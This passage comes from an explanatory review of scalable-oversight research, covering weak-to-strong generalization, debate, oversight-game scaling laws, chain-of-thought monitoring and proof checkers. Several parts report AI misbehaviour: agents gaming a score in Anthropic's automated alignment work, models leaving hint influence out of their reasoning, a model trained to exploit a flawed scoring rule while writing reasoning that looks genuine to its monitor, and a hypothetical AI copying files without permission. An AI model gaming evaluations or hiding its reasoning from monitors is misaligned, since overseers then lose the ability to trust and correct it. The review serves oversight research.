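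The theorem guarantees that the student has a lower average error than the supervisor, but the student can still do worse on particular inputs. Suppose there are two equally likely inputs, the correct answer to both is 1, and the student can only give both the same answer. The supervisor labels them 1.4 and 1.0, and the student learns to answer 1.2, the average of the two labels. The supervisor's average squared error is 0.08 and the disagreement is 0.04, so the theorem allows the student an error of at most 0.04, which is exactly the error it has. But the supervisor was right about the second input, and the student is now wrong about it by 0.2.

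If the labels were both 1.4, the student would copy them perfectly without improving on them. A weak overseer's consistent mistakes are therefore the hardest for the student to avoid learning.

Disagreement alone doesn't show that a student has improved. Suppose the supervisor's answers, 1.4 and 1.0, were correct. The student would still settle on 1.2 and the disagreement would still be 0.04, but all of it would be the student's error. Someone without the correct answers can't tell the two cases apart. Charikar and colleagues also prove a version of the result for a student that can only get close to the truth, with an extra error term that grows with the student's distance from the truth.

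Other researchers have relaxed the remaining conditions. In *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) extend the result to classification, using an unusual training objective that averages many strong models. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) drops the convexity condition and gives an explicit leftover term that must be small for the student to do better. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies how weak labels bring out features that the strong model already has, but its results don't cover the accuracy of the final answers.

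### When the gain shrinks or disappears

Burns and colleagues drew the supervisor's and the student's examples from the same source. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained a weak image classifier on ordinary pictures and had it label pictures with 19 kinds of corruption for a strong student. For 11 of the 19, the student did worse than its weak supervisor. A method that learns which of several weak supervisors to trust did considerably better on unfamiliar data.

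*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger improvements when the two models are closer in size, which matches the chess results.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes the largest recovery and its limits. Two human researchers spent seven days adapting earlier methods to a pair of small open models, and recovered 23 percent of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five more days and reached 97 percent. Their best method recovered 94 percent on math and 47 percent on coding, tasks it had not been developed for. When Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it produced no statistically significant improvement.

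Some of the agents also gamed the score. One noticed that the most common answer to a math problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. Anthropic found and disqualified such entries. In its full report, Anthropic concludes that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from ideas to the design of evaluations. Evaluation is a serious limit here because calculating the recovered gap requires correct answers, which an overseer of a more capable AI would often lack. Even if the strong model recovered 100 percent of the gap, it would only match the ceiling's average accuracy and could still fail in rare cases.

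### Judging a stronger model's answers

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how a judge's or monitor's success changes with the gap in capability. They rated general capability by *Elo score*, a system from chess, using scores from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. With a gap of g points, the weaker player's chance of winning is

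1 / (1 + 10^(g/400))

or about 9 percent at 400 points. Engels and colleagues then had many pairs of models play four oversight games. They gave each model separate scores as overseer and as opponent in each game, and fitted lines relating those scores to general capability.

| Game | Overseer's task | As general capability rose | Overseer's success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Vote out a hidden opponent | Both sides improved, overseers faster | 13.5% |
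| Debate | Pick the correct side | Judges improved, debaters stayed level | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden function in a program | Both sides improved, opponents faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a simulated AI contained | Overseers improved, opponents stayed roughly level | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7 percent success rate is barely better than chance. It looks like an exception because a judge who guesses is right half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. Success rates generally fell further as the gap between overseer and model widened, with Debate leveling off near 50 percent.

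Engels and colleagues calculated these rates from the fitted lines rather than measuring them directly. The calculation also allows chains of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so two steps that each work 70 percent of the time both succeed only 49 percent of the time. The opponents were following instructions to deceive, and models that deceive for their own reasons might do better or worse. The rates show that oversight can become much harder as the gap grows, but the specific numbers apply only to these games.

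### People who trust the model too much

In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people judged answers from a version of GPT-4 that they knew was usually but not always right. In one study, 192 people without specialized knowledge judged its answers to questions on which it was 75 percent accurate, so someone who always deferred to it would have scored 75 percent without catching any of its errors.

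Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, people researched the model's answers online, some with a research guide that the model had written. With or without the guide, they became more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones, so new evidence doesn't always correct an overseer who interprets it in light of an existing belief.

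Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed an earlier experiment with more encouraging results, in which people assisted by a model outperformed both unassisted people and the model alone. The assisted people probably did well partly because they had knowledge the model lacked, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

### Debate and criticism

In *debate*, models argue in front of a weaker judge, who can use each side's arguments to find flaws in the other's. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a version in which one model proposes a solution to a coding or logic problem and another agrees or disagrees. The judge sees the whole problem, and the baseline is a judge who hears only the proposer.

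Debate raised the judge's score, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five model pairings and had no effect in the other two. Most of the gain came from accepting fewer wrong solutions. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges checked less themselves once a critic took part. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, especially since the three that benefited were also the most capable.

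A single criticism gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Extra rounds may matter more when a judge's verdicts train the model. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that extra rounds helped a weakened judge stay accurate for longer. With a rebuttal round, training under the weakened judge nearly matched the accuracy reached under a normal judge with one fewer round. But the judge's reliability still declined during training, at about the same rate in both cases.

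A weak judge can also do better with a format other than debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this improved results by 6.3 percent on average with the weakest judge, but stronger judges did about 3 percent worse. The comparison used one pair of debating models.

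All these experiments measure error rates on questions with known answers. As with informed oversight, a low rate may not hold against a model that searches for answers the judge will accept.

### Predicting what a stronger model will do

Tests of prediction come closest to the earlier theorems. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) show a predictor a question, such as whether a certain patient has heart disease, and a model's answer to it. The predictor then guesses the model's answer about another patient, whose description differs in at most two details. It guesses once without the model's explanation of its first answer and once with it.

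Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, removing 11 to 37 percent of their errors. Predictors gained more from a model's own explanation than from one written by another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

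But 5 to 15 percent of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue toward four men or swerve into four women. It chose to continue and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve.

Explanations may help less with mistakes and unusual behavior, which an overseer most needs to predict. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested five predictors, ranging from Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8, on such behavior in response to open-ended prompts. The original models' explanations did not improve the predictions. After training, the models' explanations helped the weak predictors but hurt the strong ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong.

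A predictor can also be accurate without knowledge of the model it is predicting. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), predictors had to guess how a text classifier would label new examples. The classifier was wrong on half of them, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would score 50 percent. Yet on several datasets, predictors that had seen only the task and the names of the categories scored above 70 percent, so they must have made many of the same mistakes as the classifier. Poché and colleagues suggest that the predictors were mostly solving the task themselves, and adding explanations changed their guesses little.

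A weaker overseer can't use this shortcut on problems it can't solve, so a good record on easy problems may not carry over to hard ones. This is an inference, because neither Mayne and colleagues nor Poché and colleagues designed their tests to study a capability gap. Their tests also involve one answer at a time, whereas an agent may take hundreds of steps to complete a task.

No test of this kind can give a worst-case guarantee. Even if a predictor made no errors on 7,000 independent questions, its true error rate on similar questions could still be as high as about 1 in 2,300, at the 95 percent confidence level. The test would set no limit on its error rate on different kinds of questions.

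### Whether reading the reasoning works like nudging

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. An overseer who reads this reasoning receives new information at every step, much as a nudged tracker receives measurements. The comparison is an inference, since no theorem connects the two, but it helps show where the overseer's errors come from.

In ordinary text generation, the state is the text so far. An overseer who sees the prompt and all the reasoning therefore sees the complete state, while weather forecasters never have complete measurements of the atmosphere. But the overseer lacks an accurate model of how the AI will use that text.

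Readings are often less complete in practice, because several companies show users only summaries of their models' reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested what an overseer loses by reading only the answers of models given misleading hints. When a model's reasoning acknowledged a hint's influence, the answer did not mention it 55.4 percent of the time. In 11.8 percent of the cases where a hint had an influence, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged it, although the hint itself was still in the prompt.

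Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, prove a limit on what reading the reasoning can add. Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning and Y the property that the overseer wants to detect, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. For an ideal monitor, the gain in accuracy over reading the prompt alone is at most

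√(2 I(Y; Z | X))

where I is the information that the reasoning carries about Y beyond what the prompt already gives. If that is 0.02 natural units (about 0.03 bits), the gain can't exceed 20 percentage points. The nudging theorems limit how large the error can be, whereas this one limits how much the readings can help.

A real monitor can fall short of the ideal in two ways. It may misread the agent's reasoning and so expect the wrong output, which resembles the model error in nudging. It may also misjudge the output, for example by failing to see that a program is harmful. Nudging has no equivalent of this second error, because error in nudging is a distance. A copy of the agent would not misread it, but a copy is neither weaker nor independent.

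Stronger models don't necessarily write reasoning that weaker ones can use. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weak models the opening parts of about 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 stronger models and recorded how often the weak models could then finish the problem. The correlation between a stronger model's accuracy and the usefulness of its reasoning to weak models was −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate, but its reasoning was the second least useful. Kimi-K2-Thinking was an exception, with the third-highest accuracy and the most useful reasoning.

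The main test used only problems that the strong models had solved, so it shows whether reasoning leads a weak reader to a right answer, but not whether the reader would notice a wrong one. In a separate test, usefulness partly predicted how well weak monitors could check math and logic, but it predicted this less well for reasoning that depended on facts.

Training can also change what a model writes. Anwar and colleagues trained a model on math problems with a flawed scoring rule and also rewarded it for satisfying a monitor. The model learned to exploit the flaw while writing reasoning that looked genuine. Adding a reward for reasoning that is informative about the output reduced the problem. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) uses a similar approach and reports that monitors predicted safety-related behavior better on three benchmarks. So training can make an overseer's readings better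 or worse, and test results for one version of a model may not hold for the next.

### Proof checkers: oversight without tracking

Combining debate, explanations and monitoring helps an overseer only to the extent that these methods fail in different cases. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but once in ten cases if their failures always coincide. Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that many AI safety techniques share failure modes.

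A proof checker can offer stronger assurance without tracking the AI at all. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that Anthropic and then OpenAI had released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, which had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs came with versions for the proof checker Lean.

The theorem concerns the *permanent* of a square table of numbers. For the table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc, while the better-known determinant is ad − bc. Computers can calculate determinants of large tables efficiently, but the theorem implies that no method using only additions and multiplications can do the same for permanents, because the number of operations needed grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

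A proof in Lean is a series of steps, each of which must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A small program at Lean's core checks the steps one by one. It can do this without a model of why the AI chose a step, without predicting the next one, and without being able to find the proof itself. As with checking the factors of a large number, the AI's failed attempts don't affect the check.

Proof checking gives a worst-case guarantee. If the checking program is correct and the axioms are consistent, no author, however capable or deceptive, can get the program to accept a proof of something that doesn't follow from the axioms. In the oversight games, by contrast, success rates fall as the capability gap grows.

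The guarantee covers only the written requirement. Suppose a company asks an AI for a sorting program and a proof that the output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, so the checker will accept the proof. To rule this out, the company also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Dung and Mai argue more generally that a mathematical guarantee of safety can still allow a catastrophe if it defines safety too narrowly.

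People therefore have to check that the formal statement means what they want. For VP ≠ VNP, they need to read the Lean definitions of the permanent and a computation, which is far less work than following the proof. Mathematicians had agreed on those definitions long before the AI wrote anything. People can state a rule that limits an agent to listed payments almost as precisely, but nobody has a comparable definition of a harmless business plan. A proof about the payment rule would also need an accurate description of the payment system.

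Checking a proof also verifies only the statement being proved. An AI could copy files without permission while working on a correct proof, and the checker would still accept the proof.
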